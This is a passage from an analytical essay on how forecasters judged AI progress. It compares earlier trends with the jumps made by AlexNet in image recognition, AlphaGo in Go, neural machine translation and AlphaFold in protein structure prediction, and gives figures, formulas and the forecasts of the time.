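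How many years of earlier progress AlexNet's gain represents depends on how error is measured. The raw error rate had been falling by about 2.5 points a year. AlexNet cut it from 25.7 to 16.4 per cent, a drop of 9.3 points, or nearly four years of progress. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves about three. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also reports three years for the raw error rate. It reports four on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error counts equally, and six for the reciprocal of the error rate. AI Impacts prefers the last two scales, since going from 50 to 49 per cent wrong is surely easier than halving an error of 2 per cent. However, two earlier contests are too few to establish the shape of the old trend.

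The jump changed a whole field, and it looks more serious than its size of three to six years suggests, because the runner-up's error of 26.2 per cent was no better than the best of the year before. Hand-designed features had stalled, at least for that year, and the earlier trend would have stopped without a change of mechanism. The progress that followed mattered even more than the jump. By 2015 deeper networks had cut the error by a further factor of three, to roughly 5 per cent, while a straight line through the results up to 2011 would have predicted about 16 per cent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives 5.1 per cent for the better of two people who tried the task.

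The strict version of the rule would have done badly here. A forecaster following it in 2011 would have projected progress from hand-designed features, because neural networks had not done well on large collections of ordinary photographs. But whether neural networks counted as proven depends on how one describes the task. They could already read digits with an error below 0.3 per cent, close to human performance, and in 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues published networks for classifying pictures of objects. Neural networks were therefore proven for recognising objects in small pictures, but not for sorting large photographs into a thousand categories.

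The loose version would have kept the networks on the list, but it would have done so in 1990 too. A forecaster using it that year could easily have expected machines to recognise photographs by 2000, as many enthusiasts did. Getting the date right also required knowing roughly how much data and computing a network would need, and nobody had a good way to estimate that.

After the demonstration, forecasting from the now-proven mechanism worked very well. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics processors). Results did improve this way, although later researchers also contributed many new techniques. The team also expected gains from a first stage of training on unlabelled pictures, but the networks that won over the next few years mostly did without it.

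### Forecasts from 2012 and 2013

Few people at the time wrote forecasts precise enough to score. Three documents come close, all from around the time of the ImageNet result or shortly after it.

In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne published an influential estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes their statement that the tasks computers can do "ultimately depend upon the ability of a programmer" to write rules for every contingency, and calls it a forecast that deep learning proved wrong. The criticism is fair to that sentence, since AlexNet was already sorting photographs by rules that no programmer had written. But it is a little unfair to the paper, which rated 47 per cent of American jobs as highly exposed to automation and expected machine learning to widen what computers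 could do.

The same passage says that computers do relatively well when "the criteria for success are quantifiable", a claim that has held up much better. Nobody could write down how to recognise a leopard, but anyone could check whether an image was labelled correctly, and backpropagation requires only correct labels. As Erdil observes, clear criteria still matter, because developers can use them to train a model by trial and error. Frey and Osborne mistakenly treated knowing how to do a task and knowing how to judge the result as one requirement.

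In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (*New Yorker*, November 2012), the psychologist Gary Marcus called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it had no way of representing causal relationships, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, had no obvious way of making logical inferences, and would probably have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling". He also noted that the strongest systems of the day, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson, used techniques like deep learning as one element among many.

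Marcus described deep learning in 2012 accurately, and he carefully wrote "no obvious ways" rather than "no ways". But he gave no dates, and readers could easily assume that the method would continue to lack what it lacked then. Dreyfus made this inference from current limits to future ones in 1965, and Marcus made it much more cautiously.

The most specific of the three came from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student and not yet at Tesla. In October 2012, Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, discussed a photograph of Barack Obama. A man is weighing himself while the president, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale, and people in the background laugh. Karpathy listed what a viewer must know to find it funny. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. A scale measures force, so the reading will be too high. The man can't see the foot, he probably cares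 about his weight, and the onlookers are amused because they know he is about to be confused. (The list contains a small slip of its own. Karpathy places the scene in a hallway, but the caption in Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, places it in a university volleyball locker room.)

Karpathy compared this with the contests of the day, which required a single label or a box around an object, and called the state of the field "pathetic" next to the task ahead. He rejected the suggestion that researchers needed only far more images, video and perhaps text, plus a good learning algorithm. He thought crucial pieces were missing, and that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. He concluded that "we are very, very far".

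About nine and a half years later, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind tried the same photograph on a model called Flamingo. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the model from a network already trained on images and another already trained on text. They froze the weights of both and trained new layers to pass information from the first to the second. The training data came from the web and included text and pictures from about 43 million pages, some two billion captioned images and 27 million short videos. The model could then answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences.

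According to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*, Karpathy called the demonstration with the Obama picture "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong, and the person asking had steered the model heavily, but he thought it was "clearly on track". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) included clearer successes on other pictures. One was a photograph of chicken nuggets arranged like a map of the world, with a caption about the beauty of the earth seen from space. GPT-4 explained that the joke came from the mismatch between the grand caption and the silly picture.

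So machines could explain a visual joke, at least in chosen examples, a little over ten years after Karpathy's post. Both demonstrations should be discounted somewhat because companies choose the examples they publish. The Obama photograph and Karpathy's explanation of it had also been on the web for a decade, so a model's training data could have included both.

It is hard to say whether he was wrong, because he gave no date, and ten years may count as "very far" to a doctoral student. He was right that pieces were missing. Flamingo's text half was a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017, so no list drawn up in 2012 could have contained it. But he guessed the wrong pieces, since neither model had a body or lived through anything. The approach he dismissed, using more images, video and text with a better learning algorithm, is roughly what worked. A loose forecaster who backed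 that approach in 2012 would have been right about the direction, but would still have depended on an invention five years away.

Erdil describes how forecasters then repeated the mistake of projecting from a single mechanism, this time learning from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules. The leading systems between 2012 and 2019 worked this way, and a popular book on the economics of AI accordingly described the technology as cheap prediction. Its readers could expect better predictions in more places, but not most of what Flamingo could do.

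### Go, and the estimate of ten years

By 2014, AI researchers knew that neural networks could recognise images. The forecasts for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, therefore test whether people took a proven mechanism into account once it was well known.

The approach that won at chess had not worked for Go. A player has an average of 35 possible moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go, according to Big Think's summary of a *Wired* article. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It is also much harder to write a rule that judges who is ahead halfway through a game of Go, where one stone can matter fifty moves later.

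The French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way around the second problem in 2006 with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each possible move leads to a win. It then spends more time on the promising moves and builds a tree of likely continuations. Nobody has to write a rule for judging a position, because the program judges it by the results of these games. These programs soon reached the level of strong amateurs, and in July 2014 Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto suggested in *Go-bot, go* that randomness might finally let computers master the game.

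Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, had just beaten a top professional, but only with a four-stone head start. In the *Wired* article *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*, Levinovitz (2014) asked him when a machine would win without one. He guessed about ten years and added that he disliked making predictions. Big Think's summary turned this into a forecast that computer dominance was "at least 10 years out". This changed a hesitant central estimate into a minimum wait, a far stronger claim that nobody in the article had good grounds to make.

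In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept gaining roughly one dan, or grade, a year.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. That was about eight years earlier than the ten-year estimates implied.

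Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the first of these results in *AlphaGo* and explained the method, which kept the tree search and added two neural networks.

1. The team trained a first network on 30 million moves from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent.
2. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and the team's software adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely.
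3. The team trained a second network to estimate, from the position alone, which side would win.
4. During a game, the tree search concentrated on moves that the first network rated highly. It judged the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end.

The first network narrowed the search tree, and the second made it shallower because the program no longer had to rely only on games played to the end to judge a position. Both were convolutional networks that took the board as input much as AlexNet took a photograph.

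Hardware mattered, but it doesn't explain most of the gap. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 250 points means winning about four games in five. Crazy Stone rated about 1,930. AlphaGo rated about 2,890 on one machine with eight graphics processors and about 3,140 on a cluster with 176. So 22 times as many processors added about 250 of the 1,210 points between Crazy Stone and the full system, roughly a fifth. The single machine was about level with Fan Hui, and the cluster was clearly stronger than him. With only one graphics processor, the program lost around 700 points because it could not run its networks often enough in the time allowed. The networks needed a fair amount of computing to be of much use, but the returns fell quickly after eight processors. In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, ran on a single machine and beat the version that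 had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

Under the strict version of the rule, a forecaster in 2014 would have listed Monte Carlo tree search, since it was the only mechanism that had produced strong Go programs. Projecting its recent rate of progress gives Bostrom's estimate of a decade. Neural networks had also been applied to Go, including one that Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained in 2008 to predict expert moves. But a network that predicts expert moves doesn't necessarily win games, so the forecaster could reasonably have left that work out.

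Under the loose version of the rule, the list of proven mechanisms included everything needed by the spring of 2014: tree search from Go, convolutional networks from image recognition, and trial-and-error learning from DeepMind's Atari-playing programs. But nobody had shown that they worked in combination, and the rule doesn't cover combinations. A list of 20 mechanisms contains 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible threes, nearly all of them useless, so a forecaster who counted every one would expect far too many breakthroughs. Still, there was some reason to expect this combination to work, because the networks were good at assessing images quickly and Go programs lacked a way to do the same with board positions.

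One miss is also weaker evidence against Coulom's judgement than people tend to think. Suppose he meant that a machine had an even chance of winning within ten years, at a constant hazard rate. The chance of a win by March 2016, 22 months after the article, would then have been about 12 per cent, so the win would have been unlikely but not astonishing. His estimate was badly wrong only if he meant that a win before, say, 2020 was almost impossible, and his dislike of predictions suggests that he didn't.

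The most accurate prediction of when a computer would master Go came from someone who was wrong about the method. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, predicted in 2007 that a computer would reach world-champion level in Go within ten years. He expected it to use the exhaustive search that had worked in chess, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. AlphaGo reached that level within his deadline, but it used Monte Carlo search guided by neural networks, which he had not mentioned.

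## Machine translation

AlphaGo added neural networks to a method that Go programmers already used, but in translation neural networks replaced the existing method. Researchers had steadily improved a working mechanism for more than ten years, then abandoned it within about two. One of the best-known arguments that computers could not do a task was also about translation.

### The box in the pen

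In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed the public a computer that translated Russian into English using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Even so, the demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who warned of the "first step fallacy", thought hopes of fully automatic translation did harm, because research groups held out for it when they could have been building aids for human translators. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) makes the case against full automation with a story about a small boy looking for his toy box. The boy finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this pen is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed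 that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work that out.

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that a program that associates "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the French *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand", but will also choose it in "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means a playpen. A reader gets both right by knowing roughly how big inkstands and playpens are. The machine would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and it would have to draw inferences from the encyclopedia, because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs, for example, also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way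 to make a machine do this. Bar-Hillel concluded that as long as such sentences turned up occasionally, a translation as good as a professional's would need a human editor.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. The possible English renderings of each word in a 20-word Russian sentence may combine in tens of thousands of ways, and a program that cuts these to about eighty seems nearly finished. He thought the remaining work would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few per cent could never be done.

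The claim about existing programs was well supported, but the claim about imaginable ones covered methods that nobody had thought of. Dreyfus extended his argument in the same way a few years later. Bar-Hillel's forecast was firmer by 1962, when he counted himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). However, the same passage left room for progress if there was "a radical change in the whole approach". Anthony Oettinger, who worked on Russian translation at Harvard, agreed with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963).

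### Phrase-based translation and its rate of progress

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey whose appendix contained the pen argument, also criticised the "overestimation of statistics". By the early 2010s the proven method was a statistical one, *phrase-based translation*. It uses a large collection of human-translated texts, such as parliamentary records, and works in four steps.

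1. Match up the words in each pair of sentences, by finding which words tend to occur together across millions of pairs.
2. Record every short run of words with its translations and how often each occurs. This is the phrase table.
3. Cut a new sentence into runs that are in the table, and try many combinations of their translations in various orders.
4. Score each candidate by how common its phrase translations are and how likely its words are to follow one another in the target language, and keep the best.

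The last step typically considered about five words at a time, so a word early in a long sentence could not affect one near the end. Nobody wrote an encyclopedia for these systems, but their counts reflected a little of the knowledge one would contain, because people write about boxes being in some places more often than in others.

Researchers measured progress mainly with *BLEU*, a score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It compares the machine's output with a human translation, called the reference. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the machine's runs that also occur in the reference, written p1 to p4. Then

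BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), with r the length of the reference and c the length of the output. People usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference is "The box was in the playpen" and the machine writes "The box was in the pencil", the shares of the machine's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 76 out of 100, which is very high. "The toy box was inside the playpen" scores 0 because it has no three-word run in common with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, which smooths out such accidents, but the score still barely penalizes the kind of mistake that worried Bar-Hillel.

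Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, compared the English-to-German systems the university had entered in the field's annual contest on the same set of news sentences. From 2013 to 2016, the phrase-based system's score rose from 20.3 to 21.5, or 0.4 points a year. The score of a statistical system that also used grammar rose from 19.4 to 22.1, or 0.9 points a year.

Ratings by people are harder to compare over time, because for years the contest's judges only ranked each year's systems against one another. In 2014 Yvette Graham and colleagues had people rate old and new systems on one scale of 0 to 100. For seven European language pairs, the best systems gained an average of 10 points between 2007 and 2012, or two points a year.

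### Neural translation and Google's switch

In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues in Montreal showed that a neural network could translate whole sentences by itself, and so did a Google team that included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet. Their networks had two halves. The *encoder* read the source sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers after each word, so that the final list represented the whole sentence. The *decoder* started from that list and wrote the translation one word at a time, taking into account the words it had already written. Backpropagation adjusted the weights of both halves together, using sentences paired with their translations.

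Sutskever's team scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best statistical one. But their system had to fit every sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length, and in Cho's experiments translation quality fell sharply as sentences got longer.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio fixed this a few months later with *attention*. The encoder now keeps a list of numbers h_j for every source word j. Before writing output word i, the decoder gives each source word a relevance score e_ij, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

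a_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik), c_i = Σ_j a_ij × h_j.

The decoder uses c_i to choose the word. The network learns from the same training sentences how to score relevance, so it can draw on a distant word when that helps. When it translates "pen", it can in principle give weight to "box" and "in", and to their order. The 2017 transformer kept attention but no longer processed the input one word at a time.

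In September 2016, Google announced that it had built a neural translation system and was already using it for Chinese to English. By November it had switched eight language pairs to neural translation. Google reported that the new system cut translation errors by an average of 60 per cent, but nobody had counted mistakes. Bilingual people had rated translations of isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale of 0 to 6, and the figure measured how much of the gap in average ratings between the old system and human translators the new system had closed. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 per cent of the gap.

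### How large the jump was

Quality did jump, as well as the method changing, but estimates of the jump's size differ.

| Measure | Earlier progress per year | Neural gain over the old method | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, Edinburgh's English to German, 2016 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | About 3 |
| Human ratings of Google's system, six directions, rescaled to 0–100 | 2 points | 7 points | About 4 |
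| BLEU, Google's first English to French results | Under 0.9 points | 7 points | More than 8 |

The first row uses the faster of the two statistical systems as the old method. Using the slower one would increase the gain to about eight years. The second row is rough because it applies Graham's rate to different languages and raters. The third comes from an article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus in *The New York Times Magazine*, in which the head of Google Translate said the team had made less than half that improvement in the previous four years. Google's product may have been improving more slowly than the best research systems.

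A jump of three to eight years is similar to AlexNet's or a little larger, but short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. Anyone following neural translation separately would also have had some warning. On Edinburgh's test sentences, the best neural entry scored 18.9 in 2015, below every statistical system, and 24.7 a year later.

### Hofstadter, Microsoft and whole documents

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested Google's new system for *The Atlantic* in January 2018. One passage described a couple's belongings as his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so Google's French used the same words for his and hers, and the contrast was lost. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it. He thought machines could in principle translate novels and jokes one day, but only if they had ideas,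 emotions and experiences like ours, which he believed was "extremely far away".

Two months later, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings that bilingual people gave to machine and human translations. The raters judged one sentence at a time, and about half of the 2,000 or so test sentences were originally written in English, which tends to make them easier to translate back.

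Samuel Läubli, Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators, using only articles originally written in Chinese. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine's version 50 per cent of the time and the human's 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human's version 52 per cent of the time and the machine's 37 per cent. On fluency they preferred the human's version in both cases, which cast doubt on Microsoft's parity claim even for single sentences. A likely reason that documents matter is that a system translating each sentence separately can give one company three different names without any single sentence looking wrong.

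Hofstadter and Microsoft wrote about very similar systems. Hofstadter described their faults well but assumed that only something like a human mind could fix them. Microsoft treated success on isolated news sentences as success at translation.

### Human and machine translations since 2022

The annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now includes human translations among the entries without telling the judges which they are. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examines contests in which expert annotators marked individual errors. Human translations came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 they came first in none of three, ranking between second and ninth. The organisers commissioned these translations, and their quality varies. The annotators found errors in 19 to 87 per cent of the human segments, depending on the language pair, so a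 system that beats these translations would not necessarily beat the best translator available.

The organisers chose harder texts for 2025 and supplied whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine translator, or tied for best, in 14 of 16 language pairs, and matched or beat the human translation in ten of those. Human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. From English to Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 out of 100 and the human 70.5. Literary texts got the highest marks of any text type, which would have surprised Hofstadter, but the English source was an amateur story, and judging a translation by its errors can miss an author's voice.

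Results were much weaker in some smaller languages. Human translators beat Gemini by 87.5 to 77.6 in Icelandic and 83.1 to 78.8 in Estonian. In Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human 9.6, but the annotators barely agreed with one another, so the scores are almost no evidence that Gemini translated better. Gemini did do well in at least one smaller language, Bhojpuri, which is spoken in India and Nepal, where it scored 94.9 and the human 92.6.

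The 2026 contest added instructions on how to translate each text. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the rankings from the judges' published scores and placed human translation from scratch first overall. Machine output that a person had edited came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. However, human translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs in that analysis, including English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where humans had also won in 2025. A language model used as a judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries differently, with edited machine output first and human translation from scratch in the middle of the table.

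Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate each document and used automatic quality scores to pick the best version. Of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, mostly Russian, and of the 198 chosen for Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Fluent text scored well even in the wrong language. When the strongest models supplied the translation, the team's results for Kazakh and Armenian were among its closest to those of the best systems in the contest.

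Bar-Hillel would have recognised many of the mistakes that remain in major languages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that defeat most leading models but that a good translator can handle. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translation has to mark the nurses as male or female, and the record shows that they are men, but all the leading models used the feminine word. On the 911 examples chosen for testing, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42 per cent, and the human translations passed about 99 per cent. Contributors picked sentences on which models fail, so the 42 per cent doesn't measure everyday performance. When the researchers told models what to watch for, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 per cent, so the models could usually write the right translation but had missed the problem.

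### What a forecaster would have missed

In 2012, a strict forecaster, who counts only proven mechanisms, would have missed neural translation because no neural network had yet translated ordinary sentences by itself. They would have expected phrase-based systems to keep improving by half a BLEU point to a point a year, and by the end of 2016 that forecast would have been three to eight years behind. A looser forecaster, who also counts unproven mechanisms, would have included neural networks, since researchers in Spain had trained small ones with a similar design to translate toy sentences in 1997. But this would have helped no more with the date than it did for images. By the end of 2014, two years before Google switched to neural translation, the strict forecaster would have included it too.

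It was easier to forecast when machines would match people than how they would do it. In 2016, Google's old system trailed human translators by about 11 points out of 100. At Graham's rate of two points a year, it would have caught up around 2022. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median of eight years, or 2024, for matching an amateur who is fluent in both languages. Both estimates were close, even though phrase-based systems would probably have stalled long before then. A forecaster following the strict rule would have mistaken the limits of phrase tables for the limits of machine translation.

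Bar-Hillel argued that good translation requires knowledge of the world, which no program of 1960 could have. This was sound, but later programs acquired much of this "universal encyclopedia" by learning from enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing it down. Bar-Hillel also claimed that no imaginable program could have such knowledge. That claim proved wrong, and it was unsupported even at the time because Bar-Hillel had only examined programs that people had to fill with facts by hand. Bar-Hillel's recommendation that people edit machine translations remained useful much longer. In 2026, that combination still beat every purely automatic system when the judges' scores were averaged by document.

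## Protein structure prediction

The methods used in Go and machine translation each changed once, and forecasters left few predictions about either that can be scored. But biologists have held a blind contest in predicting protein shapes every two years since 1994, with new questions and independent judges each time. In 2020 a system from DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, did much better in that contest than specialists had expected, although researchers had already published most of its components.

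### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, each of which is known as a *residue* once it is in the chain. The order of the residues, called the *sequence*, is easy to read from DNA. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years, so for about half a century researchers tried to compute it from the sequence.

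The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest whose organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve or have not yet published. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which assessors compare with the experimental results without knowing which team made which prediction. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of the system, most targets are harder to predict than a typical newly solved structure.

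The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the definition. Software lays the predicted chain over the real one, and then

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4,

where P1 is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of its true position, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If 40 per cent of the residues are within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 80 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70.

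*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' overview of the 2018 round, gives rules of thumb for interpreting scores. A random model scores between 20 and 30, a model above about 50 usually has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 has many of the fine details. At about 90, a prediction is competitive with an experimental structure, because experimental structures contain errors too.

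### What worked by the mid-2010s

The most accurate method was to start from a related protein whose structure a laboratory had already solved. Proteins with a common ancestor usually have similar shapes, so a modeller can use the relative's structure as a *template* and adjust the parts that differ. CASP's hardest category, *free modelling*, contains the proteins for which nobody can detect a relative with a solved structure.

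For proteins with no known similar structure, modellers mostly used *fragment assembly*. A program takes short pieces of chain from known structures, tries them in many combinations, and keeps the combinations that an approximate energy formula rates as most stable. The number of combinations grows very quickly as the chain gets longer. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018), which reports on the 2016 round, credits this method with most of the good models of proteins under 100 residues, but good models of longer proteins had been very rare.

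The third method, *coevolution*, uses the history of a protein family. Suppose two residues are far apart on the chain but touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes the other smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. A modeller can use this in three steps.

1. Line up the sequences of hundreds or thousands of related proteins, position by position. This is called an alignment.
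2. Find the pairs of positions that tend to change together, and treat the strongest pairs as contacts, which usually means within 8 ångströms of each other.
3. Search for a shape that brings all the predicted contacts together.

Researchers first proposed in 1994 that residues that touch in a folded protein could be predicted by finding those that tend to change together across related sequences. Accuracy barely improved from about 2000 to 2014, even though sequencing laboratories were producing huge amounts of new data. Only about a fifth of the most confident predictions for residues far apart in the sequence were right. One obstacle was that residues can change together without touching. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together. In the early 2010s, several groups turned to statistical models that consider all pairs at once and can separate direct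 links from indirect ones, and accuracy rose.

| Round | Results on hard targets | Share of top contact predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CASP10, 2012 | No protein over 100 residues scored above 50 | About 20% |
| CASP11, 2014 | Four did | 27% |
| CASP12, 2016 | Half of 32 did | 47% |
| CASP13, 2018 | Best models above 60 on the trend line, even for the hardest | 70% |
| CASP14, 2020 | About 85 for the hardest | No further gain |

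In 2014 the evidence was still mixed on how much information about contacts helped. CASP's online summary of its rounds highlights a 256-residue protein, unlike any known one, that a team modelled more accurately than anyone had managed at that size. But *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* describes an experiment from the same round in which 19 groups received laboratory measurements showing which residues lay close together in some very difficult proteins. Their average score, counting the best of five attempts, rose only from 40.9 to 42.0. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that better information about contacts would not be enough.

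### The first AlphaFold

A contact table has a row and a column for every residue, and each cell records whether that pair touches. The table can be treated as an image, so the convolutional networks that had succeeded at image recognition could be trained to correct errors in it. Jinbo Xu's group built the first serious version of this in 2016. A few weeks before the results of the 2018 contest, Xu published a version that predicted the distance between each pair of residues instead of just whether they touch.

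DeepMind entered for the first time that year with AlphaFold, which Senior, Evans and colleagues, in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, also describe as guided by predicted distances. For every pair of residues, a neural network assigned probabilities to many possible distances. The team converted these probabilities into a smooth energy function, which is low where the distances are likely, and adjusted the chain step by step to reduce the energy. They had tried more complicated ways of folding the chain, including fragment assembly, but found halfway through the contest that this simple descent worked just as well.

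The fullest account by an outsider comes from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own system. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, wrote that there had been almost no progress on hard targets in the ten years before 2012, and that AlphaFold had delivered about 1.8 times the gain that the 2012–2016 trend predicted. He thought this was because AlphaFold combined two advances that others had made separately. Xu had better information about distances but a basic folding program, while Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a sophisticated folding program but only contacts. Because they worked largely in secret, nobody had put the two advances together. AlQuraishi guessed that without AlphaFold the field might have taken until 2020 to do so.

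### What was new in AlphaFold 2

DeepMind largely rebuilt the system for 2020. AlphaFold 2 works roughly as follows.

1. It collects related sequences and any usable templates.
2. A neural network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for the pairs of residues. Using attention, the method that had transformed translation, it updates each table repeatedly with information from the other.
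3. A second part of the network turns the result into positions in space, with an estimate of how reliable each one is.
4. The output goes back in as input for several more passes.

During training, backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the final three-dimensional structure more accurate. The first AlphaFold's network learned only to predict distances, and a separate procedure then folded the chain.

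Much of this had precedents, as AlQuraishi explained after the contest in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020).

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | What existed before |
|---|---|
| Attention in place of convolution | Standard in language models since the 2017 transformer |
| Training from sequence to final structure in one system | AlQuraishi's own model and another called NEMO, neither of which was competitive |
| Networks that handle a rotated structure consistently | A research area several years old, recently extended to transformers |
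| Templates | A standard part of the field for decades |
| Repeated exchange between the raw alignment and the table of pairs | Only simpler versions |

The last row is the strongest candidate for a real invention. Earlier systems reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions before passing it to the network. AlphaFold 2 kept the raw sequences, so it could learn which of them to rely on and detect patterns involving more than two residues at a time.

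Jumper, Evans and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2021, and a repost titled *AI Can Now Predict Protein Shapes With Near-Perfect Accuracy* followed in 2026. They also ran ablations, retraining the network with parts removed to see how much each one mattered. Removing templates made little difference, and most other single removals reduced accuracy modestly. Accuracy fell most when they removed both the repeated passes in step 4 and the special form of attention that step 3 uses in three-dimensional space. Removing only one of these had a much smaller effect. AlphaFold 2's accuracy therefore came from several parts working together rather than from one trick that a forecaster should have spotted, and a list of the parts would have given little idea of how well they would combine.

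AlphaFold 2's median score over all targets was 92.4. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of the 2020 round, report that it scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and that another group did better on only four. Some of its worst scores may not reflect prediction errors. On one target, the predicted structures fitted the raw laboratory measurements better than the experimenters' own structure did.

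### How many years of progress

AlQuraishi's 2018 post allows a rough estimate of the earlier pace. He wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, average scores on hard targets would reach about 85 in four years. From about 60, that is a little over 6 points a year. AlphaFold's gain was 1.8 times what the older trend would have given, so the older pace was about 3.5 points a year. The next table applies AI Impacts' method to each jump.

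| Jump | Measured against | Years of earlier progress | After subtracting two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2018 | Pace of 2012–2016 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| AlphaFold 2, from 60 to 85 | Pace of 2016–2018 | 4 | 2 |
| AlphaFold 2, from 60 to 85 | Pace of 2012–2016 | 7 | 5 |
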